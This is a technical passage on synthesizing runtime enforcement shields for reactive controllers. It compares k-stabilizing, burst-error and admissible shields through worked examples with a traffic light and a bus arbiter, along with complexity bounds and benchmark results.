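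The rules assume that the intended output was one of the correct ones. Bloem and colleagues mention a more cautious version in which, after an error, the monitor continues from the set of all states. This drops the assumption, but the shield must then handle more possible futures.

### The recovery counter and the fail-safe mode

The last part of the violation monitor limits how long a repair may last. In the 2015 construction, a shield is $k$-stabilizing if it deviates for at most $k$ consecutive time steps after a wrong output, counting the step of the error. These steps form the recovery period. The monitor tracks this period with a counter $c$, which ranges from 0 to $k$ and is initially 0.

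| What happens in the time step | Tracked states afterwards | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Some tracked state explains the output | The successors of those states | $c - 1$, or 0 if $c$ was already 0 |
| No tracked state explains the output, and $c \le 1$ | All states the controller may have meant to reach | $k$ |
| No tracked state explains the output, and $c > 1$ | The fail-safe state, permanently | None |

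The shield may deviate in a time step if the counter is above 0 at the end of that step. With $k = 2$, an error sets the counter to 2, so the shield may deviate. In the next step the counter falls to 1, and the shield may deviate again. In the step after that the counter falls to 0, and the shield must copy the controller's output.

If an error arrives while $c$ is above 1, it falls within a recovery period, and the monitor enters its fail-safe state permanently. In this state, the shield still enforces the specification but may deviate any number of times. With $k = 1$, the counter never exceeds 1, so the monitor cannot enter this state.

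Bloem and colleagues justify the fail-safe mode by assuming that violations are rare. The mode keeps the monitor small, because a second error leads to one fixed state instead of a larger set of guesses, and it makes a $k$-stabilizing shield more likely to exist. They also describe a variant that resets the counter to $k$ after the second error. Wu, Zeng and Wang, in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* (2016), object that a short burst of errors can make the shield ignore a controller long after it has recovered. Their error-avoiding monitor has no fail-safe state.

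### The deviation monitor

The deviation monitor has two states, $t_0$ and $t_1$. In each time step it reads the controller's output $\sigma_O$ and the shield's output $\sigma_O'$. It moves to $t_0$ if they are equal and to $t_1$ if they differ, whatever its previous state.

The comparison covers only the outputs, so $t_0$ does not mean that the controller's internal state matches the real situation. For example, Bloem and colleagues experimented with a bus arbiter that, under one rule, must not start another access during a burst of four transfers. They planted a bug that makes the arbiter miscount if the bus is not ready when the burst begins. The arbiter then starts the next burst one step too early, so the shield switches the start signal off.

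The arbiter continues as if the new burst had started, so it keeps the start signal off for the next few steps. The shield outputs the same value, and the deviation monitor immediately returns to $t_0$. By this measure the repair lasts one time step, although the arbiter keeps counting transfers for a burst that never started.

### Combining the monitors in a game

The synthesis tool builds the shield by running three automata side by side. The violation monitor reads the input and the controller's output. The deviation monitor reads the controller's output and the shield's output. The correctness monitor, a copy of the specification automaton, reads the input and the shield's output.

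Together they form the board of a safety game. In each step, the environment chooses the input $\sigma_I$ and also the controller's output $\sigma_O$, since the shield has to work with every controller. The shield replies with $\sigma_O'$. If $\delta^u$, $\delta^t$ and $\delta$ are the transition functions of the three automata, the game moves from state $(u, t, q)$ to state $(u', t', q')$, where

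$$q' = \delta(q, \sigma_I, \sigma_O'), \qquad u' = \delta^u(u, \sigma_I, \sigma_O), \qquad t' = \delta^t(t, \sigma_O, \sigma_O')$$

Here $u$ stands for the full state of the violation monitor, which consists of a set $w$ of tracked states and the counter $c$. A state of the game is safe if the released trace satisfies the specification so far and the shield has not just deviated outside a recovery period. In symbols, the safe set is

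$$F^s = \{\, (u, t, q) \mid q \in F \;\wedge\; (u = (w, 0) \Rightarrow t = t_0) \,\}$$

where $F$ contains the safe states of the specification automaton. In the fail-safe state, only the condition $q \in F$ remains.

For the traffic light with $k = 1$, suppose the game is in a state where the monitor tracks {F}, the counter is 0 and the correctness monitor is also in F. The controller outputs gg. The shield cannot release gg or rg, because both violate the specification. It can release gr, which keeps the correctness monitor in F, or rr, which takes it to N. Both outputs deviate from the controller's, which is allowed because the error has set the counter to 1.

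The difference appears in the next step if the controller outputs rg. This output is consistent with the violation monitor's state, so the monitor records no error and the counter falls to 0. The shield must now copy rg, which is safe if the correctness monitor is in N but not if it is in F. Releasing gr in the first step therefore loses the game, while releasing rr wins. With $k = 2$, gr would also win, because the shield could deviate once more and release rr in the second step.

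The same reasoning applies to every other error in this example. From N, both roads can stay red or either can turn green, so the shield can follow any correct output that comes next. A 1-stabilizing shield for the traffic light must therefore replace every wrong output with rr. The reason to prefer rr to gr comes from the limit on deviation, since the two safety rules alone don't favor either output.

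A standard algorithm computes a winning strategy $\rho$, which gives an output for each combination of game state, input and controller output. The game's states become the shield's states. In state $g$, the shield reads the input and controller output $\sigma = (\sigma_I, \sigma_O)$, emits $\rho(g, \sigma)$ and moves to the resulting game state. All analysis of possible futures takes place before deployment. At run time, the shield only updates its state and emits the output given by $\rho$, so it can act within the time step.

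If the game has no winning strategy, Bloem and colleagues' tool increases $k$ by one and tries again. For the traffic light with the emergency vehicle, it found a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. After optimisation, the circuit had 5 one-bit latches and 41 logic gates. Its behaviour needs only three states, which correspond to the three safe states of the specification.

This shield was tested on a traffic light controller with two planted bugs. In the first, the controller switched the green light from the farm road to the highway without first turning both lights red (rr). The shield output rr for one step and then let through the controller's gr, which is green for the highway and red for the farm road. In the second, the controller turned only the highway light red when an emergency vehicle approached, and the shield turned the farm road light red as well.

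### Recovery without a fail-safe mode

The definition of 2017 covers any number of errors, however close together. It starts from a correct trace and replaces some of its outputs with wrong ones. Let $\sigma_O^f$ be the resulting sequence of outputs, $E$ the set of time steps with a wrong output, and $\sigma_O^*$ the sequence that the shield emits when it reads $\sigma_O^f$. The shield is $k$-stabilizing if, for every correct trace and every such replacement, its own trace satisfies the specification and each deviation occurs soon enough after an error:

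$$\sigma_O^*[j] \neq \sigma_O^f[j] \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, i \in E : \; 0 \le j - i < k$$

This formula follows the written description in Könighofer and colleagues' paper, which counts the step where the error occurs as one of the $k$ steps. The paper's printed formula has $j - i \le k$, which would allow one more step.

The new violation monitor has no fail-safe state. If another error occurs during recovery, the monitor enlarges the set of states it tracks, as in the table for the traffic light, and recovery continues. A Boolean flag $d$ replaces the counter. An error turns the flag on, and the shield may deviate while the flag is on. The shield uses an additional output, $z$, to turn the flag off when it is ready to follow the controller again.

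Winning the safety game is no longer enough, because the shield can win without ever ending a recovery period. For example, a traffic light that shows rr forever after one error would win by never using $z$. Könighofer and colleagues therefore add a Büchi condition, which requires a play to visit a given set of states infinitely often, in this case the states in which the flag is off.

The tool first solves the safety game and removes every move that could lose it. It then solves the Büchi game on the remaining moves by computing the states from which the shield can force recovery to end in one step, then in two steps, and so on. The shield recovers as quickly as it can guarantee by always moving to a state that needs fewer steps. The largest number of steps gives $k$, so the tool no longer has to try one value of $k$ after another.

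The Büchi condition alone would allow recovery periods to grow without limit, for example from 2 steps to 4 to 8. Bloem and colleagues point out that a strategy with such growing periods needs infinite memory. The algorithm's strategy depends only on the current state of the game, and the game has a finite number of states, so the recovery time is bounded.

In the 2017 game as printed, a controller that errs in every time step keeps the flag on whatever the shield does, so every shield would lose. The definition of $k$-stabilization avoids this problem because it measures how long after a recent error each deviation occurs. The game matches the definition only if errors pause long enough for a recovery period to end.

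### Specifications without any bound

For some specifications, a single error can cause an endless deviation. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, a controller with outputs $o_1$ and $o_2$ must either output $o_1 \wedge \neg o_2$ in every step or keep $o_1$ off in every step. Suppose it begins by switching both on, which is wrong under either option. The shield must then commit to one option, but the controller may follow the other from then on. The shield would then have to deviate from the controller in every later step, even though the controller's later outputs are consistent with one of the allowed options.

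Humphrey and colleagues found the same problem in a realistic setting, an unmanned aircraft whose planner sends it from one waypoint to the next. When the planner orders the aircraft to stay too long in a restricted zone, the shield sends it to a waypoint outside. The planner still issues commands as though the aircraft had stayed. The next waypoint it orders may be two moves from the aircraft's real position, so the shield has to deviate again. If the planner keeps changing direction, the aircraft may never catch up.

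### What synthesis costs

The time needed to build a shield follows from the size of the game. Let $n$ be the number of states in the specification automaton. The 2015 violation monitor has up to $2^n$ sets of states, each combined with $k + 1$ values of the counter, and one fail-safe state. The deviation monitor has 2 states and the correctness monitor has $n$. The number of game states is therefore at most

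$$x = \big((k+1) \cdot 2^n + 1\big) \cdot 2 \cdot n$$

A game with $x$ states has at most $x^2$ transitions between different pairs of states. Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions together, which gives $O(k^2 \cdot 2^{2n} \cdot n^2)$. (Bloem and colleagues also include a factor for properties that engineers have already proved about the controller, but none of their experiments uses this option.)

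In the 2017 construction, the flag has two values and there is no fail-safe state, so the game has at most $m = 2 \cdot 2^n \cdot 2 \cdot n = 4n \cdot 2^n$ states. Solving a Büchi game takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions, which is $O(m^3) = O(n^3 \cdot 2^{3n})$. The paper's theorem gives a smaller bound, $O(n^3 \cdot 2^n)$, but the counts in its proof lead to the larger one.

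For a specification with 18 states, $m$ is almost 19 million. Actual games can be much smaller, because many sets of states never occur. The traffic light has four states including the error state, which gives 16 possible sets, but its violation monitor uses only six.

The number of sets that occur depends on how much uncertainty an error creates. Könighofer and colleagues tested their tool on common specification patterns. One pattern requires a signal to occur within 256 steps, and its automaton has 259 states. The tool built a shield for it in 33 seconds with a fail-safe mode and 39 seconds without. Another pattern requires one event to occur before another, within 12 steps of a trigger. Its automaton has only 14 states, but removing the fail-safe mode increased the time from 5.4 seconds to 168 seconds and the circuit from 2,901 gates to 49,840. In this case, an error leaves the monitor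 with a large set of states to track.

### The bus-arbiter experiments

The most direct comparison of shields with and without a fail-safe mode uses nine combinations of rules for the bus arbiter. Könighofer and colleagues report the smallest recovery bound $k$ and the synthesis time for each.

| Set of rules | Automaton states | $k$ with fail-safe mode | Time (s) | $k$ without fail-safe mode | Time (s) |
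|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| P2 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| P3 | 12 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.26 |
| P4 | 8 | 2 | 7.8 | 2 | 12 |
| P5 | 15 | 2 | 65 | 5 | 117 |
| P6 | 18 | 2 | 242 | 5 | 325 |
| P7 | 12 | 1, with cooperation | 45 | 2, with cooperation | 66 |
| P8 | 17 | 2, with cooperation | 98 | 5, with cooperation | 129 |
| P9 | 23 | 2, with cooperation | 432 | 5, with cooperation | 786 |

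The two values of $k$ are not directly comparable. For P3, the shield with a fail-safe mode recovers in one step, but this guarantee lapses if a second error interrupts recovery. The shield without one may need five steps, but its guarantee holds however often the controller errs. Removing the fail-safe mode made synthesis 1.3 to 1.8 times slower for the six largest jobs, P4 to P9. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that, for the arbiter, the time saved by using a fail-safe mode does not justify losing the ability to recover. The pattern with 14 states shows that this conclusion does not hold for every specification.

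No $k$-stabilizing shield exists for P7, P8 or P9, whatever the value of $k$. This was not known in 2015, when the tool ran for an hour on each set without finding a shield and Bloem and colleagues attributed the timeouts to the number of states and signals. The figures for these sets are for admissible shields, which guarantee recovery where possible and otherwise depend on the controller's cooperation.

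## The error-avoiding monitor: replacing the transitions that lead to unsafe states

An error-avoiding monitor performs the functions of both a violation monitor and a deviation monitor, but it has no fail-safe state. Wu and colleagues designed it for burst errors, in which the controller produces another wrong output before the shield has recovered from the last one. Whenever the controller errs, the monitor moves to a guess state, regardless of how many errors came before.

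### Two errors in a row

The argument for the new monitor relies on a small example. The example's specification automaton has one Boolean input and two Boolean outputs, written as two digits. State 0 is the initial state, and states 0 and 1 are both safe.

| State | Input 0, output 00 | Input 0, output 01 | Input 0, output 10 | Input 0, output 11 | Input 1, output 00 | Input 1, any other output |
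|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | unsafe | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | unsafe | 1 | 0 | unsafe | unsafe | 1 |

For this specification, Wu and colleagues ran a 2-stabilizing shield of the 2015 kind and their own shield on the same nine steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller's output | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
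| 2-stabilizing shield | 00 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| Burst-error shield | 00 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |

The controller makes errors in steps 3 and 4 by sending 11 while the input is 0. Both shields replace 11 with 01 each time. The second error falls within the 2-stabilizing shield's recovery period from the first, so that shield enters fail-safe mode and sends 01 for the rest of the run, even though the controller makes no more errors. The burst-error shield copies the controller's output again from step 5 on.

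For a bus arbiter, the same failure could mean that after two glitches the shield denies every request, which enforces mutual exclusion but makes the arbiter useless.

### How far the criticism reaches

Wu and colleagues state that no 1-stabilizing shield exists for this specification and that the 2015 method can do no better than a 2-stabilizing one. But under that method's published rules, a shield that replaces every wrong output with 10 is 1-stabilizing.

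The reason is that safe state 0 accepts every output that safe state 1 accepts, and the same output leads to the same next state from either. So if a shield's own output has taken the specification to state 0, the shield can copy any output that the controller could correctly send from either state. When the input is 0, replacing a wrong output with 10 always leads to state 0. When the input is 1, the only possible error is 00 in state 1. Every correct output then leads back to state 1, so 10 is as good as any other.

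On the nine-step trace, this shield sends 10 in steps 3 and 4 and copies the controller in every other step. Like every 1-stabilizing shield, it cannot enter fail-safe mode. Bloem and colleagues' tool tries $k = 1$ before $k = 2$, so by the published rules it should have returned a shield that handles this burst.

The problem is real for specifications whose smallest $k$ is 2 or more, and Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2017) limit the criticism to these in *Safety Guards*. They define a burst error as a series of consecutive errors and name radiation interference and memory failure as causes. In their example, a driver presses the brake after the accelerator. The rule requires the car to apply the brake and close the throttle, but the controller leaves the throttle open for two steps in a row. The shield closes it both times and then goes back to copying the controller's output. A 1-stabilizing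 shield could also handle this burst, because the pedals alone determine the automaton's next state and only one output is correct.

Even where $k$ must be at least 2, the older approach does not depend on a fail-safe mode. Bloem and colleagues had already described a variant that resets the counter after a second error, which the 2016 paper does not discuss. Könighofer and colleagues' 2017 definition allows any number of errors. Pandya and Wakankar (2019), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, wrote that definition as a logical formula and also read it as letting the shield deviate throughout a burst of errors, provided it stops within $k$ steps once the controller stays correct.

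The criticism therefore applies to one design choice from 2015, which its inventors had presented as optional. The remaining distinctive claim for the 2016 method is that it needs no recovery period, and that claim depends on how the monitor counts errors.

### Building the monitor

The algorithm begins with a copy of the specification automaton and removes every transition into an unsafe state. It repeats the following steps.

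1. Pick a transition that leads from some state $s$ to an unsafe state, and delete it.
2. Add a guess state and redirect the transition there. The guess state stands for all the safe states that the controller could have reached from $s$ with a different output under the same input.
3. Give the guess state the outgoing transitions of all those safe states.
4. Where two of these transitions carry the same label but lead to different states, merge them into one transition to a new state that stands for both destinations.
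5. If one of the merged destinations is unsafe, go back to the first step and replace it with safe alternatives too.

The procedure ends when no transition leads to an unsafe state. The result is the violation monitor $U$, which reads the input and the controller's output. As in the 2015 construction, its states are sets of specification states, so only finitely many different ones can arise. However, the pseudocode adds a new state each time, so the procedure ends only if the tool reuses the existing state when the same set recurs.

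The tool then runs $U$ side by side with the deviation monitor, which is in $t_0$ if the shield has copied the controller's output and in $t_1$ if it has changed it. This product is the error-avoiding monitor. A state of the product is unsafe in three cases:

- $U$ is in a safe state of the original specification and the deviation monitor is in $t_1$. The controller has done nothing wrong, so the shield had no reason to change its output.
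- $U$ is in a merged state that contains only safe states and the deviation monitor is in $t_1$. Every state the controller may have been in accepts its output, so again the shield should have copied it.
- $U$ is in a guess state and the deviation monitor is in $t_0$. The controller has violated the specification, and copying its output would pass the violation on.

The last case is stricter than anything in the 2015 construction because it requires deviation when an error occurs, while the 2015 construction only permits the shield to deviate.

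Wu and colleagues say they measure deviation by the Hamming distance, the number of output signals that differ. But the deviation monitor records only whether the two outputs are equal, so changing one signal counts the same in the game as changing all of them.

### The bus rule by hand

The paper's worked example is a rule for a bus arbiter, $G(\neg R \rightarrow X(\neg S))$, where X means "in the next step". If the bus is not ready in one step (R is false), no transmission may start in the next (S must be false). R is an input and S is an output. The specification automaton starts in state 0. After each safe step, it is in state 0 if R was true in that step and in state 1 if R was false. S can be true or false in state 0, but making S true in state 1 leads to state 2, which is unsafe.

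The paper draws the forbidden transition from state 1 as a single edge labelled S, regardless of R. The algorithm replaces this edge with one to a guess state, 2g. If the controller had sent $S = 0$, the automaton would have moved to state 0 or 1, depending on R, so 2g stands for the set {0, 1}.

Next, 2g receives the outgoing transitions of states 0 and 1. When $S = 0$, these transitions are the same for both states. When $S = 1$ and R is true, state 0 leads to 0, but state 1 leads to the unsafe state. The algorithm replaces the unsafe state with 0, the safe destination under the same input, and calls the result guess state 3g. When $S = 1$ and R is false, replacing the unsafe state in the same way gives guess state 4g, which stands for {1}. The complete monitor has five states.

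| State of $U$ | Stands for | R=1, S=0 | R=1, S=1 | R=0, S=0 | R=0, S=1 | On entering this state, the shield must |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | copy S |
| 1 | {1} | 0 | 2g | 1 | 2g | copy S |
| 2g | {0, 1} | 0 | 3g | 1 | 4g | change S |
| 3g | {0} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | change S |
| 4g | {1} | 0 | 2g | 1 | 2g | change S |

Suppose the monitor is in state 1 when the bus becomes ready and the arbiter starts a transmission in the same step ($R = 1$, $S = 1$). This is an error because the bus was not ready one step earlier. The monitor moves to 2g and the shield changes S to 0.

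In the next step, the bus is not ready and the arbiter again starts a transmission ($R = 0$, $S = 1$). This is allowed because the bus was ready in the previous step. However, the monitor moves from 2g to 4g, where the shield must change S and so cancels the allowed transmission. The transmission would have been allowed whatever the intended output was one step earlier, because only R determines the choice between states 0 and 1, and the shield reads R.

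Splitting the forbidden edge from state 1 into two edges, one for each value of R, removes the mistake. An error with $R = 1$ then leads to a guess state for {0}, and an error with $R = 0$ leads to a guess state for {1}.

| State of $U$ | Stands for | R=1, S=0 | R=1, S=1 | R=0, S=0 | R=0, S=1 | On entering this state, the shield must |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | copy S |
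| 1 | {1} | 0 | a | 1 | b | copy S |
| a | {0} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | change S |
| b | {1} | 0 | a | 1 | b | change S |

In the run above, the monitor moves from 1 to a and then to 1, and the shield lets the lawful start through. The whole shield reduces to one formula and one bit of memory:

$$S'_n = S_n \wedge R_{n-1}$$

with $R_{-1}$ set to true. It cancels a start exactly when the bus was not ready in the previous step.

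An algorithm should not produce different shields from these two drawings, because both describe the same specification. This algorithm requires the deleted edge and its alternatives to "share common input", and an edge that ignores R shares an input with every alternative. Splitting all edges by input letter beforehand solves the problem, and the 2015 rules do this automatically because they treat each input separately. The paper does not say whether the tool splits edges this way. Either way, the damage in this example is limited to one step after each error, because 3g and 4g both stand for the same specification state.

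### Solving the game

As in the 2015 construction, the tool adds the correctness monitor, which checks the shield's output. It combines the correctness monitor and the error-avoiding monitor into a safety game, in which a state is unsafe if either monitor is in an unsafe state.

The fixed-point calculation is the mirror image of the one for the winning region. It collects the states from which the shield must lose, starting with the set $L_0$ of unsafe states:

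$$L_{n+1} = L_n \cup \{\, g \mid \exists \sigma \; \forall \sigma_O' : \delta(g, \sigma, \sigma_O') \in L_n \,\}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a combination of input and controller output, and $\sigma_O'$ is the shield's output. Each pass adds to the losing set every state in which, for some $\sigma$, no shield output avoids the states already in the set. When a pass adds no states, the states outside the set form the winning region of the game, and any strategy that stays inside this region can serve as the shield.

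In the bus example as printed, the error-avoiding monitor has five safe states and the correctness monitor has two, so there are ten safe combinations. The first pass removes the two in which the error-avoiding monitor is in a state that allows a start (0 or 3g) while the correctness monitor is in state 1, which forbids one. If the controller sends $S = 1$ in either combination, the shield must copy it and break the rule. The second pass removes nothing, because R moves both monitors in step and the other eight combinations never lead to the two removed.

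Wu and colleagues shorten the calculation by first solving two smaller games, one on each monitor. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the winning regions of these games. A play that wins the full game also wins both smaller ones, so the full winning region lies inside $W_1 \times W_2$, and the tool can start from this product. For the bus rule, the product contains the ten combinations just described, close to the eight in the final winning region.

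### Safe states that are already lost

The 2015 construction computes the winning region of the specification before it builds the violation monitor. The 2016 algorithm skips this step and redirects only the transitions into unsafe states. Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel (2017), in *DCSYNTH*, object that the resulting shield copies the controller's output until a violation occurs, so the algorithm may fail to produce a shield even for an enforceable specification.

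The automaton with states $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_x$ from the background section confirms this. State $r_1$ is safe, but a shield can no longer guarantee safety from there, so it has to prevent the step from $r_0$ to $r_1$.

In the 2016 construction, the step to $r_1$ is not an error, because $r_1$ is not unsafe, so the shield must copy the output. The correctness monitor then moves to $r_1$, and the environment wins the game with its next input. The tool would report that no shield exists.

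Wakankar and colleagues avoid the problem by treating agreement with the controller as a preference that the specification can override. A smaller change would also work, which is to compute the winning region first, as Bloem and colleagues do, and treat every state outside it as unsafe. All 27 benchmarks in the 2016 paper yielded a shield, so the problem may matter little for specifications like those.

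### Outputs that could be right or wrong

After an error, the next output may be allowed in one tracked state but not in another. The two constructions handle this case in opposite ways.

| Which tracked states accept the output | 2015 violation monitor | 2016 error-avoiding monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | No error. The shield must copy once recovery is over | No error. The shield must copy |
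| Some of them | No error. The shield must copy once recovery is over | Error. The shield must deviate |
| None of them | Error. The shield may deviate | Error. The shield must deviate |

Wu and colleagues do not discuss the middle row, but their bus example shows how they treat it. Guess states 3g and 4g each merge a safe destination with an unsafe one, and the paper lists them as safe only when the shield's output differs from the controller's. Wu and colleagues say they conservatively assume that the controller may err at any time, which is the opposite of Bloem and colleagues' presumption of innocence.

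The stricter rule can prolong a deviation indefinitely. For example, the controller in the nine-step trace could instead send 00 in every step from step 5 on, with the input still 0. After the two errors, the monitor tracks {0, 1}, and only state 0 accepts 00.

The 2015 monitor drops state 1 and records no error, so the 1-stabilizing shield copies 00 at once. In the 2016 construction, the same output counts as an error. The algorithm replaces the unsafe destination with the safe alternatives, 0 and 1, so the monitor returns to a guess state for {0, 1}. The shield therefore has to change the output in this step and every later one until the controller sends something other than 00. This does not happen in the published trace because the controller sends 10 in step 5, which leads to state 0 from both tracked states.

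The same rule would have an easily noticed effect on the traffic light. Suppose the first road has the green light and the controller sends gg once, then rg for many steps. The monitor cannot rule out that gr was the intended output in the faulty step, so it records an error in every rg step that follows. The shield may release neither rg nor gg, so the second road stays red until the controller changes its output. By contrast, the 1-stabilizing shield sends rr once and then lets rg through.

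The 2016 shields "recover instantaneously" in the sense that they have no recovery period and copy the controller in every step where the monitor records no error. But the monitor also records errors for outputs that the older method would not count as errors. A shield can therefore recover instantly in this sense while overriding a controller that has been behaving correctly for a hundred steps.

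The 2017 definition instead measures how soon after a wrong output each deviation occurs. In the modified trace, only steps 3 and 4 need to count as wrong, but the 2016 shield deviates forever, so it is not $k$-stabilizing for any $k$ under this definition. A 1-stabilizing shield does exist for the same specification.

The arbiter rules G1+2+3+5 (P6 in the earlier table) give a second reason for doubt. Könighofer and colleagues found that 5 is the smallest recovery bound for these rules without a fail-safe mode. If that is right, it holds for every possible shield, so the burst-error shield for these rules must also deviate, on some trace, at least four steps after the controller's last error.

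Pandya and Wakankar describe the burst-error shield more simply, as one that must satisfy the specification and, in each step, chooses the safe output closest to the controller's, without looking ahead. Such a shield doesn't have to deviate from an ambiguous output, so it copies one whenever its own past outputs allow this. It could still get stuck deviating in the modified trace. If its last output left the specification in state 1, it cannot release 00, and 01 and 10 are equally close to 00. Only 10 leads to state 0, where the deviation would end, but choosing by closeness in a single step does not favor 10 over 01.

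### Benchmarks

Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on 27 specifications from a Toyota fuel-control benchmark, federal rules for engine and brake control, the traffic light, common specification patterns, and the bus arbiter. The table shows a selection. The column on bursts gives the paper's result for the $k$-stabilizing shield, and the burst-error shields passed in all 27 cases.

| Specification | States in specification | $k$-stabilizing shield handles bursts | States in $k$-stabilizing shield | Time (s) | States in burst-error shield | Time (s) |
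|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota powertrain | 23 | Yes | 38 | 0.2 | 38 | 0.3 |
| Traffic light | 4 | Yes | 7 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Event within 512 steps | 515 | Yes | 515 | 509.1 | 515 | 54.4 |
| Until-property, bound 4 | 6 | Yes | 15 | 0.1 | 145 | 0.1 |
| Until-property, bound 8 | 10 | Yes | 109 | 0.2 | 5,519 | 4.5 |
| Until-property, bound 12 | 14 | Yes | 753 | 6.3 | 27,338 | 1,414.5 |
| Arbiter G1+2+3 | 12 | Yes | 22 | 0.1 | 22 | 0.1 |
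| Arbiter G1+2+3+5 | 18 | No, needs 1 more step | 370 | 191.8 | 1,405 | 61.8 |
| Arbiter G1+2+4+5 | 12 | No, needs 1 more step | 101 | 3,992.9 | 253 | 472.9 |
| Arbiter G4+5+6 | 26 | No, needs 2 more steps | 252 | 117.9 | 205 | 26.4 |
| Arbiter G5+6+9e64+10 | 320 | No, needs 2 more steps | 4,648 | 1,080.8 | 9,174 | 2,182.5 |

According to the paper, the older shields already handled bursts in 13 of the 27 cases. All 14 failures came from the bus arbiter. For most of the 13, the new shield is the same size as the old one, so switching makes little difference.

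The until-property is the exception, and it is also the pattern whose circuit grew sharply when Könighofer and colleagues removed the fail-safe mode. With a bound of 12, its burst-error shield has 36 times as many states as the older $k$-stabilizing shield and took more than 200 times as long to build, even though the $k$-stabilizing shield passed the same test.

For the arbiter rules G1+2+3+5, the burst-error shield has almost four times as many states, but the tool built it in a third of the time. The new method was faster on 12 of the 27 specifications, slower on 12 and equally fast on three. These times do not isolate the effect of the new monitor, because only the new method solved the two smaller games first.

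Wu and colleagues also timed the new method without that shortcut. For "event within 512 steps", it took 511 seconds, almost exactly as long as the old method, so the tenfold gain for this specification comes from the shortcut. For G1+2+4+5, the new method took 479 seconds without the shortcut and 473 with it, so the gain over the old method has another cause.

The paper's figures are more mixed than its claim of a significant reduction in synthesis time "in almost all cases". The shortcut cut the time by more than half for five specifications, including the largest set of arbiter rules, where it fell from 7,843 to 2,272 seconds. Synthesis took slightly longer with the shortcut for eight others.

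The state counts also depend on which winning strategy the tool picks, and it picks more or less arbitrarily from the many that a game usually has. For the until-property with bound 12, the shield had 95,357 states without the shortcut and 27,338 with it. Wu and colleagues add that hardware stores a state in binary, so large differences in the number of states become small differences in memory. The shields for G1+2+3+5 need 9 and 11 one-bit registers, and those for the until-property with bound 12 need 10 and 15. These figures leave out the logic gates that compute the next state, and the number of gates can grow much faster than the number of registers. Much of the size is avoidable, since Pandya and Wakankar later built a 14-state shield for the same until-property.

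The table lists a $k$-stabilizing shield with 101 states for G1+2+4+5, found after 67 minutes. But Könighofer and colleagues later reported, in 2017, that no $k$-stabilizing shield exists for their set P7, which also has 12 states and appears to be the same set of rules. Unless the two groups used different versions of the rules, one of the results is wrong.

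## How far the repaired output strays from the controller's output

A repairing shield should change the controller's outputs as little as possible, but there are several ways to measure the change. The burst-error shield is meant to change few signals in the current step. A $k$-stabilizing shield limits the number of steps before it copies the controller again. Other shields minimize the expected deviation over a longer part of the run. At the traffic light, a single wrong output can make these aims conflict.

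### Signals changed and steps lost

The Hamming distance between two outputs is the number of signals in which they differ:

$$h(\sigma_O, \sigma_O') = |\{\, i \mid o_i \neq o_i' \,\}|$$

The traffic light has one signal per road. Suppose both roads are red (state N) and the controller outputs gg. Replacing gg with gr changes one signal, and replacing it with rr changes two. The table gives the total deviation over this step and the next, assuming the shield changes as few signals as possible in the second step.

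| Controller's next output | Total after choosing gr | Total after choosing rr |
|---|---|---|
| rr | 1 step, 1 signal | 1 step, 2 signals |
| gr | 1 step, 1 signal | 1 step, 2 signals |
| rg | 2 steps, 2 signals | 1 step, 2 signals |
| gg | 2 steps, 2 signals | 2 steps, 3 signals |

As in the earlier game from state F, if the controller next outputs rg, only the shield that chose rr can copy it. If the controller next outputs gr, both shields can copy it, and the shield that chose gr has changed one fewer signal overall.

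In this table, gr never changes more signals than rr, but it also never changes the output in fewer steps. Könighofer and colleagues compare two shields on the mirror image of the third row and prefer the one that sends rr, because it returns control one step sooner. Both shields change two signals in total, so Hamming distance does not favor either one.

The Hamming distance also depends on how engineers encode the outputs. In the aircraft case study, four signals encode the number of the next waypoint in binary. Waypoints 7 and 8 differ in all four signals, while waypoints 7 and 15 differ in only one. A shield that minimized this distance would choose waypoints by their binary codes, regardless of how far the aircraft has to fly.

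### Recovering with the controller's help

For some specifications, no shield can guarantee recovery within any fixed number of steps. Humphrey and colleagues introduced admissible shields for these cases. An admissible shield guarantees recovery in the fewest possible steps wherever recovery can be guaranteed. Elsewhere, it chooses the repair that allows the fastest recovery if the controller cooperates.

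The term "admissible" comes from game theory. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. One strategy dominates another if it recovers at least as fast against every behaviour of the environment and faster against at least one. Here the environment includes the controller, which chooses its outputs without regard to the shield.

The construction uses the same monitors and the same Büchi game as a $k$-stabilizing shield without a fail-safe mode. Only the solution of the game changes:

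1. The tool computes the states from which the shield can force recovery, together with a strategy that does so.
2. In those states, it deletes every move that the strategy does not use.
3. In the remaining game, it lets the shield choose the inputs and the controller's outputs as well, and finds the shortest route to recovery. The finished shield keeps only the choices of its own outputs.

No $k$-stabilizing shield exists for Bloem and colleagues' specification with two permanent options. When the controller's first output fits neither option, an admissible shield has to pick one. If the controller then follows the same option, the deviation lasts one step; otherwise, it never ends.

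The two published definitions give different results for this example. Humphrey and colleagues require a cooperative future for at least one output that the controller may have intended. Könighofer and colleagues later required a cooperative future for every such output, and the example fails this definition because the deviation can never end if the controller intended the other option. The algorithm is the same in both papers and needs only one cooperative future.

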